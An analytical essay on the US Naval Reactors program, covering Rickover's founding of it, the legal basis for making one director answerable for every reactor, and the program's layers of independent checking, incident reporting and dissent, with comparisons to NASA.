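# The US Naval Reactors program as a model of institutionalized technical skepticism

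## What is Naval Reactors, and what does technical skepticism mean in it?

Naval Reactors, also called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is the United States government office responsible for every nuclear reactor that drives an American warship. The Navy and the Department of Energy run it jointly. It handles each reactor from research through the disposal of the emptied reactor compartment, often decades later. At the end of 2024 it operated 97 reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). Most of them power 11 aircraft carriers and just under seventy submarines, which together make up nearly half of the Navy's major combatants. A few others are used to train crews. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the program and led it until 1982, put the number of reactors at 153 in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), including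 one civilian power station.

Admiral William Houston, the current director, was in his third year in the post by April 2026. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the fleet under his care then spanned seven classes of warship.

Congress has asked the program's head to explain its methods after at least two disasters elsewhere, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew. Congress was interested because of the program's safety record. The Department of Energy says no naval reactor has had an accident in more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

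### How a reactor drives a ship, and how it can fail one

Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and give off heat, which water carries away. In the pressurized-water design, which all American nuclear warships now use, pumps drive this water around a closed, welded loop under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The loop passes through steam generators, where the heat crosses a watertight wall into a second loop, and the water there boils because the pressure is lower. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propeller and another to make electricity, then condenses and goes around again. Because the two loops never mix, radioactive material in the first stays out of the engine room's steam. No step needs air, so a submarine can stay submerged for as long as its food lasts.

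A scram is the rapid shutdown of a reactor. Neutron-absorbing control rods go into the core, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. But fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat, at about six or seven percent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown and around one percent within hours. Water has to keep flowing past the fuel the whole time. If the flow stops, the fuel can overheat, break open and release the fragments. A submarine's crew lives beside the reactor in a sealed hull, so they can't move away from it as people living near a damaged power station can.

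Losing reactor power at sea is dangerous even when the core is undamaged. The crew depends on the reactor for air, fresh water, heat and propulsion. A submerged submarine also uses forward speed to climb, so one that loses propulsion while taking on water may sink below the depth its hull can withstand. Batteries last only a short time, and Rickover pointed out to Congress that a ship has no electrical grid to supply power when its plant shuts down. Operators at a power station can scram the reactor (shut it down rapidly) whenever they are in doubt and lose some revenue, but a scram at sea may endanger the ship while protecting the core.

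Several of the program's design habits follow from this. Rickover's plants have spare components, so that one failure neither damages the reactor nor forces a shutdown. They tolerate expected swings in power without immediate action by the operator. Their systems are simple enough for people to control directly, with little automation. Ordinary purified water cools them, in part because industry had long used water and knew how it behaves. His engineers designed for the worst credible circumstances, whereas a statistical approach would have used average or probable ones. This is usually called conservative design, which means wide margins, well-understood materials, and the assumption that conditions will be bad. Rickover wanted the margins included from the first drawing, because designers who leave them out end up adding complicated fixes that make the plant less reliable.

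### From Oak Ridge to the *Nautilus*

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain and an electrical engineer, to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how ships might use reactors. No one had yet built a reactor that could power anything. Congress had just created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and given it sole charge of developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not go ahead alone. The Commission had little interest in submarines. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, it wanted the scientists at its Argonne laboratory to study the options first, while Rickover thought the physics was largely understood and the hard part would be the engineering.

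Rickover got around the obstacle by working for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. In August 1948 the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch under him, and soon afterwards it ordered him to report to the Commission's new reactor division as well. If one employer refused him something, he could come back with a request from the other. Naval Reactors still belongs to two departments because of this double post, which statute now protects.

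Rickover had two kinds of reactor developed side by side, in case one failed. Westinghouse worked on the pressurized-water plant at the Bettis laboratory in Pittsburgh, and General Electric on a plant cooled by liquid metal at the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York. Both went to sea, but after some years with the liquid-metal plant in the submarine *Seawolf*, the Navy settled on pressurized-water reactors.

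A prototype preceded the first submarine. It was a working reactor plant of the shipboard type, built on land in the Idaho desert near Arco, and it first ran in 1953. According to Clare (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power*, Rickover insisted on building it to shipboard specifications inside a mocked-up hull, and the sailors who operated it would later crew the real ship. The ship's own reactor was built in parallel, just far enough behind to use lessons from the prototype. The submarine *Nautilus* got under way on nuclear power on January 17, 1955. Cleanup crews handed the prototype's cleared site back to the program in 2026, as Houston reported.

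### The parts of the program

A small headquarters in Washington makes all the major technical decisions. Admiral Bowman, who ran the program from 1996 to 2004, said in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003) that headquarters had about 380 people, including clerical staff, and that some fifty of them reported directly to the director. Headquarters engineers write the standards for everyone else, and its representatives are stationed at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to watch the work.

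Bettis and Knolls remain the two design laboratories. The government owns them, a contractor runs them, and together they employ nearly 8,000 people. A related site in Idaho examines used reactor cores so engineers can compare what happened to the fuel with what its designers predicted years before. Another contractor buys the heavy components, which can take private manufacturers four to eight years to make. Two private shipyards build all the nuclear ships, and four Navy yards share the overhauls and refuelings. Operators train at schools in South Carolina and on reactors there and in New York, and each must qualify on a working reactor before a first tour at sea. Navy crews must run the ships' plants for months with no scientists or design engineers aboard. Their captains routinely report to the director on the state of the propulsion plant.

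### What "institutionalized technical skepticism" means

Institutionalized technical skepticism means a set of rules, posts and habits that make an organization test its own technical claims, regardless of who holds the jobs. The phrase is an analyst's description, not the program's own. A technical claim here is any statement that safety or performance depends on, for example that a weld is sound, that a pump will start, or that a crew knows what to do when a pipe breaks.

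The best short illustration is a list of questions that Bowman gave the House Science Committee, which his staff asked about every issue, even small ones. They asked what the facts were and how anyone knew them, who was responsible, and what other ships might have the same trouble. They also asked whether the matter lay within the program's design, test and operating experience, what the worst outcome could be, and what the dissenting opinions were. The wording of the last question implies that there are dissenting opinions, so an engineer who answers "none" has presumably looked for them.

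Technical skepticism is different from general caution. A cautious Navy in 1948 would have let Argonne go on studying and built its submarine later. Rickover went from a new office to a ship at sea in under seven years. The reactor needed zirconium to encase the fuel and keep it apart from the cooling water, but nobody had purified the metal except experimentally. It would have been easier to gather just enough for the first reactors, but Rickover had his contractors work out reliable production from the start. Clare, a defense analyst, argues that this decision removed a risk, though it looked like a gamble. The doubt was specific, about whether there would be enough zirconium and whether it would be pure, and could be settled by work. Clare also credits the prototype with saving time, since it spared the builders surprises when they installed the reactor in the *Nautilus*. However, this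 is one successful project seen in hindsight, and Rickover himself told Congress that facing bad news could mean significant costs and delays.

Technical skepticism at Naval Reactors became part of the director's job, although Rickover was also very suspicious by nature. As a wartime section head, he tested a manufacturer's supposedly shockproof electrical box by throwing it at a radiator, and it shattered. At Naval Reactors he took home carbon copies of everything his staff had typed that day, including drafts, and read them at night. His representatives in shipyards and factories wrote him weekly reports that only he was meant to see, which earned them the name "Rickover's spies," according to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), an authorized history. In 2003 Bowman, the third director after Rickover, still received a copy of every recommended action before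 it went out, a practice he dated to July 1949.

It is harder to know whether the freedom to disagree also became part of the institution. Bowman told the committee that staff with opposing views presented both sides to him in person, that he gave minority opinions the same weight as the majority's, and that nobody feared reprisal. His testimony is good evidence of the procedure, but weak evidence that nobody was afraid, because his subordinates were better placed to report that. Accounts of Rickover's tenure conflict. Yang describes an office where anyone could challenge anyone on a technical matter, including Rickover. In the foreword to Duncan, a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s writes that Rickover claimed to enjoy such discussions, but that people who forgot who had the last word lost their jobs. Both accounts may be true of different people or different days.

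Technical skepticism within Naval Reactors is also distinct from outside regulation. Civilian power plants in the United States need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate federal agency that can refuse it, while Naval Reactors writes and enforces its own safety standards. Rickover said in 1979 that the Commission and its advisory committee on reactor safeguards independently reviewed the safety of his ships' operation, but he listed this as an addition to his own office's detailed review and approval. An inspector from another agency sees a sample of the work, usually after the builder has made its decisions, so most of the questioning has to happen earlier, inside the organization doing the work.

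Bowman went further and held that safety should not be a separate department's job, because everyone else would then leave it to the specialists. He still kept a small safety analysis section, whose work included independently verifying that the staff were not "normalizing" threats, or growing used to a defect because it had not hurt anyone yet. Because the program builds its own reactors and sets its own rules, it is open to the objection that it could excuse its own failures.

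### Four elements, and the temptation they work against

Under the heading "Facing the facts," Rickover told Congress that people building something complicated tend to hope it will work out, even when they have evidence or suspicions that it won't. The tendency is strongest in those who have put the most time into the project and feel that it is theirs. They also know the project best, and everyone else asks them whether it is safe. A bad design can go ahead without anyone lying if each person gives the benefit of the doubt to work they are proud of.

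Four elements of the program bear on this, and they are the ones to examine in detail:

- **Answerability.** One identifiable person answers for the whole reactor. Where several share the duty, each can suppose that another has looked into the worrying part.
- **Independent checking.** People who did not do the work examine it, and they do not answer to those who did. They have no pride invested in the result.
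- **Training.** Operators and managers learn why the plant behaves as it does as well as which switch to turn. Someone who knows only the procedure cannot tell when a reading makes no sense.
- **Willingness to stop.** Those in charge will halt work, or tear it out, when they cannot show that it is right. Without this the other three produce well-informed worry and nothing more.

Rickover had unusually strong reasons to take doubt seriously. The foreword to Duncan describes a man with many enemies who expected little mercy if anything important went wrong, and who foresaw that any serious accident would set the whole project back badly. He ordered finished installations ripped out on suspicion of a fault. He also had a more personal motive. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026) reports that Rickover, asked about his obsession with safety, replied that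 he had a son and wanted everything he built to be safe enough for that son to operate. A builder who can withstand the consequences of an accident, or who will never meet the people aboard, has less reason to question the hope that all is well.

Rickover would have disliked the list of four. He told Congress that each element of his program depended on all the others, and that singling out one as the key would not work. As an example, he described an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down. The admiral asked for a copy of just one procedure, which Naval Reactors used to identify faulty equipment, but it did not solve his problem. Rickover did not name the admiral or the ships, and as the program's founder he had some interest in believing that it only worked as a whole.

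## How is one person made answerable for every reactor?

In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Rickover told a House subcommittee that shared responsibility means nobody is responsible. He said that if you can't point to the one person responsible after a failure, there never was one. He compared the usual government arrangement to Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, in which corrupt New York politicians stand in a circle, each pointing a thumb at his neighbor.

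Rickover said the program would not have worked if responsibility for it had been divided in any of several ways. One official might have run naval reactors for the Navy and another for the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission might have put the naval program under one person and the laboratories that worked for it under another. Five or six admirals might each have held a part, as he said often happened elsewhere in the Navy. Or research, construction, training and repair might each have had a separate chief.

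Suppose a valve sits where sailors can't reach it to repair it at sea. The designer met the specification, the builder followed the drawing, the instructor taught the procedure, and the repair yard has fixed the valve four times. All of them have done their jobs, but the valve is still in the wrong place. Someone responsible for design, construction, training and repair can have it moved, and will have to keep paying for repairs if it stays. Rickover had his headquarters staff approve the school curriculum partly so that the people who designed and built the plants also had a say in how sailors learned to run them.

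Rickover's argument can't be taken quite literally, though, because he also told the subcommittee that a ship's commanding officer clearly has the greatest overall responsibility for operating its plant safely. At least two people therefore answer for the same reactor. A statement of his that the Department of Energy still prints resolves most of this conflict. It says that a person can share responsibility without reducing his own portion, and can delegate it without getting rid of it. He objected to dividing the job into pieces with nobody answering for the whole.

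### From the Atomic Energy Act to the captain

Rickover traced his authority to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor work passed to a short-lived successor agency and then to the Department of Energy, but Rickover stayed in charge of the naval part throughout and kept his Navy post. He told Congress that no other program in the Department of Defense had a single person responsible for all of it.

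Below the director, particular people at each site are responsible for its reactors. At most of the land-based prototypes in 1979, that person was a plant manager employed by a contractor. A trainee's qualification there meant that the manager was willing to answer for the plant's safety with that trainee at the controls. In a shipyard, the yard's commander or the Navy's supervisor of shipbuilding had to request permission by naval message before running a new reactor at power. Rickover personally authorized its first criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

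At sea, the chain of responsibility ends with the captain. No officer took command of a nuclear ship until Rickover had approved his results in a course at headquarters. The captain had to certify every reactor operator personally. He also had to approve each casualty drill (a practised response to a simulated equipment failure) before it took place, even when he had already approved the script.

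The director of Naval Reactors has authority only over a ship's propulsion plant, while the captain takes sailing orders from the fleet. A fleet commander may want the ship at sea tomorrow when the director wants a pump repaired first, so making the director answerable for every reactor works only if the director is hard to overrule.

### The order of 1982 and what it makes difficult

For three decades Rickover had relied on allies for this. He said that Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors had supported him fully, but that the Navy and the Department of Defense had been less consistent. On February 1, 1982, as Rickover retired, President Reagan put the arrangement into writing by signing Executive Order 12344. None of its terms mentions schedules, so the protection they give against schedule pressure is inferred from what each one makes difficult.

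The order requires the same person to head both the Navy's part of the program and the Department of Energy's (Reagan Library, 1982). An official who wants a reactor approved sooner therefore can't turn to a more lenient head in the other department.

The Department of Energy describes the director as responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, as well as for radiation control, health and environmental safety. The director also helps select, train and assign personnel. Because the job covers so much, it is hard to get a late item approved by moving it into someone else's area. Shortcuts are also less attractive, because if a director accepts a doubtful weld to meet a launch date, his own program will have to repair it.

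The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and so should be able to judge a contractor's claim that a test is unnecessary. Civilians and active or retired naval officers are eligible. According to the U.S. Code (2023), an officer who takes the post is nominated for the grade of admiral, the same four-star grade as the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. A fleet commander therefore does not outrank such a director, who also has no higher grade to seek.

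The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy appoint the director for eight years, with the President's approval, and can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. A Navy secretary angry about a late submarine would therefore have to persuade the Secretary of Energy, who does not run a fleet, before cutting the director's term short. Eight years is the length of two presidential terms, and about as long as the slowest reactor components take to manufacture. A director who orders these components early in the term may still be in the post when they arrive, and would then have to deal with any faults in them.

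In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency within the Department of Energy that also looks after nuclear weapons, and placed Naval Reactors in it. Congress limited the authority that the agency's head would have over the director. *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, section 2406 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, makes the director a deputy administrator who reports to the Secretary of Energy through the agency's head but has direct access to the Secretary. *Administrator for Nuclear Security*, also in the U.S. Code, gives the agency's head authority over all its programs except the director's functions under Reagan's order.

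A later president can ordinarily cancel an executive order. Congress prevented this for the Naval Reactors order in October 1984 by enacting a single sentence that keeps the order's provisions in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 2012). The sentence was long in section 2511 of title 50. In December 2025 Congress moved it, with the same wording, to section 6102 of title 10, among the laws on the armed forces (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

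These protections have gaps. Both secretaries work for the President, who could press them to agree on a dismissal. Congress and the two departments control the program's funding. The eight-year term also doesn't guarantee eight years of service. By the Department of Energy's dates, Bowman and his successor, Kirkland Donald, each served the full term, but John Richardson served only from 2012 to 2015, when he became Chief of Naval Operations. A statute can also do little to stop a director from rushing his own work, because he builds the reactors he judges and wants ships at sea as much as anyone.

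### Knowing enough to answer for it

Legal authority makes it clear whom to blame, but to be answerable in a more useful sense, the director has to know what is happening in every plant.

Part of Rickover's solution was to make good engineers into managers, because they could understand what people told them. He thought the idea that someone with a management degree can run any program was about as valid as the belief that the world is flat. He also kept his engineers for a long time. In 1979 about a quarter of those at headquarters had been in the program for more than twenty years, so they had joined within about four years of the *Nautilus*'s first voyage. He accepted high turnover among sailors as inevitable, so it was up to the engineers at headquarters to remember why their predecessors had designed things as they did.

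Rickover called the attitude he wanted "ownership." He explained it in an article for the first issue of *Management*, a magazine for federal managers, in September 1979. Yang reprints the article in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. Rickover argued that people should feel that they own their job and will stay in it indefinitely, and should work as if their own children would benefit. In his view, someone who treats a job as a step to the next one is a temporary custodian and will probably neglect the long term. Subordinates notice this and stop caring too. This doctrine was awkward for the Navy, where officers normally change posts every few years.

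Ownership also encourages the wishful thinking that Rickover warned Congress about. In the *Management* article he wrote that a manager must, if necessary, figuratively kill his own child, because he is a trustee for the government and not the owner. So he wanted managers to feel like owners when deciding how much care to take and like trustees when deciding whether to give up, which is hard for anyone to do. His remedy was for the person in charge to set the example, but that helps little when that person can't give up.

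Rickover relied on letters for information. He considered "management information systems" a gimmick for managers who wouldn't make the effort to find things out. Key people throughout the program wrote to him directly and regularly, in plain English, about the problems they had found, what they were doing about them and what help they needed from him. The request for help matters because once a captain has asked for something in writing, the director can't claim later that he didn't know, and has to answer for whether the captain got it.

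Each captain's letter also listed all the propulsion-plant training since the previous letter, with dates, attendance, examination grades and the name of each session's monitor. Rickover and his staff read the lists, and if the training looked inadequate, someone called the captain or, in some cases, his superior. At the prototypes, Rickover's field staff, certain contractor managers and the senior naval officer each wrote to him every week, so he could compare several accounts of the same plant.

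### One pump, from ship to director and back

As a second invented case, suppose a pump stops on a submarine and the crew restarts it within an hour. Nobody is hurt and the ship completes its mission. Under the rules Rickover described, the captain must still send him a written incident report, in addition to the Navy's usual paperwork, as he must for any equipment malfunction, operating difficulty or departure from procedure. The report has to explain what happened, why, and what the crew has done to fix the pump and keep it from stopping again.

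Rickover said he read every one of these reports and made sure the correction was adequate. His staff then studied each report in depth, with each specialist taking the part in his own field, and looked for patterns. If the same pump has stopped on three other ships of the class, the design is a likely cause, but if different pumps are stopping on many kinds of ship, the engineers might suspect the maintenance instructions or the training.

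Headquarters sends the lesson to the whole fleet in a technical bulletin and, if necessary, changes the operating manual, the design or the school course, so ships whose pumps have never stopped get the correction too. Rickover said that investigating apparently trivial failures had many times prevented something more serious. That is plausible, but he gave the subcommittee no examples or figures, and prevented accidents are hard to count.

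Rickover described one problem that he corrected. In about 1977 he learned that the fleet's electronics technicians lacked the skills to maintain the propulsion plants' electronic equipment. He ordered a five-week repair course at the prototype sites in Idaho and New York, which he would have had to request if someone else had been in charge of training.

### What if the one person is wrong?

An obvious objection to making one person answerable is that his mistakes may go uncorrected. Committee members can outvote a mistaken chairman, but nobody at Naval Reactors can outvote the director. Having headquarters set one standard for every plant is otherwise a good practice, but it also spreads any mistake in that standard to all of them.

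One person can also read and think about only so much. Fleet boards examined ships and their support facilities more than 180 times a year, and Rickover said he discussed the results with each commanding officer by phone. That comes to three or four calls a week, on top of the letters and incident reports.

Rickover replied that a person who answers for a decision can still have others check it. He wrote, in the article that Yang reprints, that even the most dedicated people make mistakes and that an independent source had to check his own work. (The next section examines how independent the program's auditors and dissenters are.) He also told Congress that mistakes were inevitable, since people could not expect to build machines more perfect than themselves, but that conservative engineering and good training made nuclear power safe anyway.

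Safety margins protect against faulty pumps and operator errors better than against a director's mistakes. A thick pipe wall can make up for a poor weld, but there is no equivalent margin for a director who backs the wrong technology or dismisses a good idea. If his staff can't change his mind, someone has to persuade the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy to remove him, or Congress to change the law. The protections that help a director resist a bad deadline also help him persist in a bad judgment. Reagan and Congress evidently thought this risk worth accepting, and for reactors they may well be right, since delay is usually easier to recover from than an accident.

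The other difficulty is that a captain who expects to be blamed has a reason to keep small failures quiet, especially when the man he reports to has a say in who commands nuclear ships. American civil aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting scheme, begun in the 1970s, that spares pilots some penalties when they report their own unintentional violations.

As Rickover described it, Naval Reactors made it risky for a captain to leave a problem out of his letter. Captains had to report every malfunction, so they couldn't claim that an event was too small to mention. Inspectors from the fleet staffs also sat in on ordinary watches for at least two hours at a time, long enough for the crew to stop noticing them and work as usual. Rickover received copies of the inspectors' reports, which could reveal what a captain had left out.

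That threat is weakest on a long patrol, with no inspector aboard. The director then depends on the ship's own records and on its officers' honesty, which depends partly on what happened to the last captain who admitted a mistake. Rickover didn't tell the subcommittee how he treated such captains or how many incident reports he received in a year. That number would have helped show whether crews were afraid to report faults, since crews that report many small ones probably aren't.

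## Who checks the work, and how independent are they?

In August 2002 NASA and the Navy began comparing how they kept astronauts and submariners safe. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in February 2003 interrupted the comparison, but NASA's team returned to Naval Reactors that spring, and NASA (2003) published a long account of the program's checks in July. The team had met with the program's staff four times and attended a training seminar, and the head of the program's reactor safety section co-signed the account for accuracy. The account is good evidence of the program's rules, but weaker evidence of how well people followed them in daily work.

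### Signatures in the factory and the shipyard

Checking begins with the manufacturer. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that many steps in making a component required an independent check and a signed statement that the step had been completed properly. By 2003 the inspectors at the thirty or so most critical suppliers worked for the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees military contractors for the Pentagon, but Naval Reactors picked them individually. They took technical direction from its field offices, bypassing their own agency's headquarters. One Naval Reactors field office also audited the agency's work.

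Before a major event such as a reactor's first startup, headquarters chooses some critical components and traces each one back through its signed paperwork. Its auditors check who installed the part, who inspected it, whether both were properly trained, who witnessed the tests and where the metal came from. The Navy calls such records "objective quality evidence." A part with a missing signature may be sound, but nobody can show that it is. After an overhaul, the yard must resolve or formally accept every such gap before the reactor runs.

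Testing a new plant requires agreement among people with different interests. A joint test group consists of the shipyard's chief test engineer, someone from the local Naval Reactors office, an officer from the ship's crew and an engineer from the laboratory that designed the plant. The shipyard presumably wants to deliver the ship on time, while the officer has a personal stake in safety because he or she will live near the reactor. The group's decisions must be unanimous, and the people it assigns to watch the plant can stop an operation if they see an unsafe condition developing.

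### How a change gets through headquarters

Headquarters must approve each design or procedure and each later change, through a process NASA has described in detail. If an engineer at one of the two laboratories wants to change a valve, for example, the laboratory must work out its recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. If anyone at the laboratory disagrees, the recommendation must include the dissent and explain why the laboratory didn't follow it.

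At headquarters, the engineer responsible for that equipment writes a reply and circulates it to everyone whose field it touches. This version, called a "tissue," is supposed to be the engineer's best effort. Each reviewer must be satisfied that the action is sound both in his own specialty and overall, so a chemist who is worried about the wiring must say so even if the chemistry is sound. Colleagues who were sent a copy only for information can ask to become reviewers or name someone else who should.

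The director gets a pink copy at the same time and can put the letter on hold. If the engineers can't agree, and their section heads can't either, those who object write a dissent and the director hears the matter. He can decide it or order more analysis. Contractors who receive the decision are still expected to raise any technical objections.

Larger designs get a second review. One laboratory leads the design of a new plant and the other reviews it independently, so the people checking the calculations could have done them themselves. In 2003 Bechtel ran one laboratory and Lockheed Martin ran the other. One contractor now runs both, so the designers and reviewers share an employer.

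Safety specialists have limited power. The head of the reactor safety section is one of about 25 section heads and has no special veto. Because he has no equipment to deliver, he is under less pressure than his colleagues to trade safety requirements against cost, but if he loses an argument, he has to take it to the director like anyone else. Each laboratory also has safety committees that report directly to its general manager. They can comment on proposals but can't block them.

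### Residents and visiting auditors

In 2003 about 240 people worked in the program's field offices, with roughly 70 at each laboratory and between six and twenty at each shipyard. They report to headquarters, not to the managers they watch. In the shipyards they usually inspect without notice, and can do so on any of the three daily shifts. A field representative who sees an unsafe operation can stop it immediately. For lesser faults, the representative writes a deficiency report, and the manager has a week to say how he will respond.

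The heads of these offices spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks. They are senior headquarters staff on a posting, and many go back to fill the program's top jobs, so they have good reason to care more about the director's opinion than the shipyard's. This makes it easier for them to report problems that would embarrass the yard than problems that would embarrass the director.

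Every two years, about twenty senior people from headquarters also audit each shipyard that does nuclear work. The official responsible for a requirement is expected to go along to see whether people are following it, and also learns whether it makes sense on a shop floor. Before the visit, the yard must honestly assess its own weaknesses in writing. The auditors criticize the yard for any problem it missed, so a manager who leaves out a known fault risks being blamed for both the fault and the omission.

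### The examining boards

A reactor with a new core can't start until its crew has passed an examination. Rickover said in 1979 that a team of at least four from his staff spent several days aboard four to six weeks before the planned startup. They interviewed the watch sections, observed drills and inspected the equipment, and the team leader recommended whether to pass the crew. Since Rickover personally authorized each startup, a failure could keep the reactor shut down.

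Crews then faced an examination every year. Rickover's senior staff once conducted these too, but in March 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations set up examining boards on the staffs of the Atlantic and Pacific fleets. A captain who had commanded a nuclear ship headed each board. A typical team had four nuclear-trained officers. The senior member had also commanded a nuclear ship, and the other three had been chief engineers on nuclear ships.

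The team spent two to five days aboard. It had the crew carry out casualty drills, questioned operators, and inspected the machinery spaces for faults and dirt. It then graded the ship and noted whether its performance was getting better or worse. By 2003 the boards also oversaw written examinations for the whole engineering department and reviewed all the department's records.

The boards had more formal independence than most of the program's checkers because they belonged to the fleet. Their power came mainly from who read their reports, which went to the ship's operational commander and the Chief of Naval Operations as well as to Rickover. A ship with significant weaknesses had to explain in writing how it would correct them, and the captain's superiors decided what else should happen to him.

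The examiners had all come up through the program and judged ships by the director's standards. They could tell whether a crew was following a procedure, but they were less likely to conclude that the procedure itself was wrong.

### Small problems on paper

Rickover gave Congress no count of the incident reports he required. A partial count emerged in 1991, when Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), examined the program. The nine land-based prototypes had by then produced about 12,000 reports, according to NASA. If all nine had run since 1953, when the first one started, that would be about 35 reports per plant per year. Most started later, so the true rate must have been higher.

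The auditors read more than 1,700 of these reports and found that the events were typically insignificant, such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. The many trivial reports suggest that people weren't afraid to file them, but these were training sites, with contractors and field representatives always nearby.

By 2003 the program sorted problems into three levels. The most serious, called incidents, required a report directly to the director. Near misses typically got a formal management review, and minor deficiencies were generally left to the ship or site, which still had to examine and correct them. The examining boards later read these local reviews to judge how well the crew found its own faults. To explain why small problems mattered, instructors lectured future captains first on megacuries of radioactivity and then on picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller.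 Captains were supposed to worry about the tiny amounts so that they would never have to deal with a large release.

After a problem, the people involved meet quickly to establish what happened. NASA's team reported that this meeting, called a critique, was held only to find facts, not to assign blame. For the most significant events, senior managers meet separately afterwards to discuss causes and long-term corrections. Separating the meetings is sensible because a sailor is more likely to admit that he turned the wrong valve if nobody in the room is yet discussing what to do about it, even though he knows his captain will find out.

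### Minority opinions

Bowman's list of questions for his staff included one about dissenting opinions. NASA recorded a stronger version of the rule, in which management is responsible for making sure an issue is critically examined when nobody disagrees. Bowman, still the director, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision without hearing differing views.

In 1996 the program's Knolls laboratory began running a three-hour seminar on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, covering the failed rocket joint and the decisions that led to the launch. More than 5,000 people in the program had taken it by May 2003, when fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session with the benchmarking team. The instructors told them that managers must seek out minority opinions.

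Rickover wanted important arguments in writing because he thought writing exposed weaknesses that people miss in conversation. Writing also leaves a record of who objected and why. Staff could discuss official business by telephone if they wrote it down afterwards, but they couldn't take any action by e-mail. The program encouraged engineers to write "Why?" documents giving the reasons for technical decisions, which must help anyone who wants to change a pump thirty years after its designer retired.

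However, an organization can announce a right to dissent that does not work in practice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA first briefed the Board on a safety system in which any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem." The Board concluded that the briefings did not reflect reality. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam that had struck its wing during launch. The team had the right expertise but little direct connection to the managers running the mission, and the Board considered this the most compelling reason communication was so poor.

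Naval Reactors also described itself to NASA's team in briefings, so its account deserves some of the same suspicion. Its process does have one advantage over what NASA's engineers had in 2003. A written dissent goes to the director, who has already seen the proposal and must deal with the dissent before the letter goes out. An engineer doesn't have to find a sympathetic manager or interrupt a large meeting.

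When someone at Naval Reactors takes a problem to the director, his line managers find out. That lets them fix the problem quickly, but it could discourage a junior engineer whose complaint is about his own boss. NASA had an anonymous reporting system as a last resort, but the NASA team did not describe an equivalent at Naval Reactors.

### When the record is false

Much of this checking relies on written records, which makes it vulnerable to falsification. For example, a submarine technician who has to sample the reactor's cooling water on a schedule might skip several samples during a busy week and write in believable numbers. The log would look complete, so the captain would see no incident to report to Washington. A supervisor who signed the log without having watched the sampling would add a second signature to the false entries.

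Someone who only reads the crew's records would probably miss this. An inspector who stays in the engine room for a whole watch might catch it, and so might an examining board. A former chief engineer might notice readings that stayed flat when a change in the plant's operation should have moved them, or ask the technician to demonstrate taking a sample and see that he is out of practice. But the board comes only about once a year, so a careful crew might get away with it for months.

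Layers of checking work best when they fail for different reasons. A rested supervisor's signature is a useful check on a tired technician, but it adds very little if both are short of time and believe that the samples never show anything. A third signature from someone who thought the same would also add very little.

### How independent is all this?

NASA's team rated checkers' independence on a scale from 0 to 5. A checker at 0 reports to the manager of the project being checked, while a checker at 5 is funded by and reports to another organization. The team rated the contract agency's factory inspectors 0 and one laboratory's review of the other's design 1. It gave the program's own reactor safety section and the laboratories' safety committees a 2, because they report to senior managers within the program. It rated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of new naval designs 4 and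 the General Accounting Office 5.

The team's examples didn't include the examining boards. The boards report to the fleet, which would probably put them at about 3 on the scale, but they apply the director's standards. So nearly all the everyday checking rates low on the scale. The checkers are independent of whoever did the work, but almost none of them are independent of the director.

In 1990, the General Accounting Office found that the safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the problem persisted in 2003. Naval Reactors would not easily pass a test of independent funding either, because its field offices and safety section belong to the program they check.

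Naval Reactors has reduced some of the pressure in other ways. The laboratories' contracts pay a fixed fee on top of costs, with no bonuses, so the contractor earns nothing extra by finishing early. Technical section heads, not the officers managing a project, take the lead in resolving technical questions. A shuttle program manager at that time had the final say on the program's technical matters, cost and schedule. The naval arrangement protects checkers from project officers trying to meet a deadline, but not from a director who is trying to meet the same one.

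Outside review was limited by comparison. NASA's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's role is narrower than the one Rickover gave Congress in 1979. The Commission and its advisory committee reviewed the classified safety analyses for new plant designs. These reviews were the only independent outside assessment of the plants' safety, apart from occasional reviews by the General Accounting Office. State and federal inspectors could also audit environmental matters that the law had not assigned to the program. A class of submarines can serve for decades after its design review, and the program checks its own work for most of that time.

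For its 1991 audit, the General Accounting Office had unrestricted access to people, facilities and records for 14 months. It counted 919 formal audits by the field offices at the laboratories in three years, or about six a week, and 199 radiological deficiency reports at one laboratory in a single month. Nearly all the issues were minor, and the auditors told a congressional panel that they had found "no significant deficiencies." The audit is the best outside evidence that the internal checks were happening. But it covered environmental, health and safety practice at laboratories and other sites on land, so it provides little evidence about crews at sea, and it is now 35 years old.

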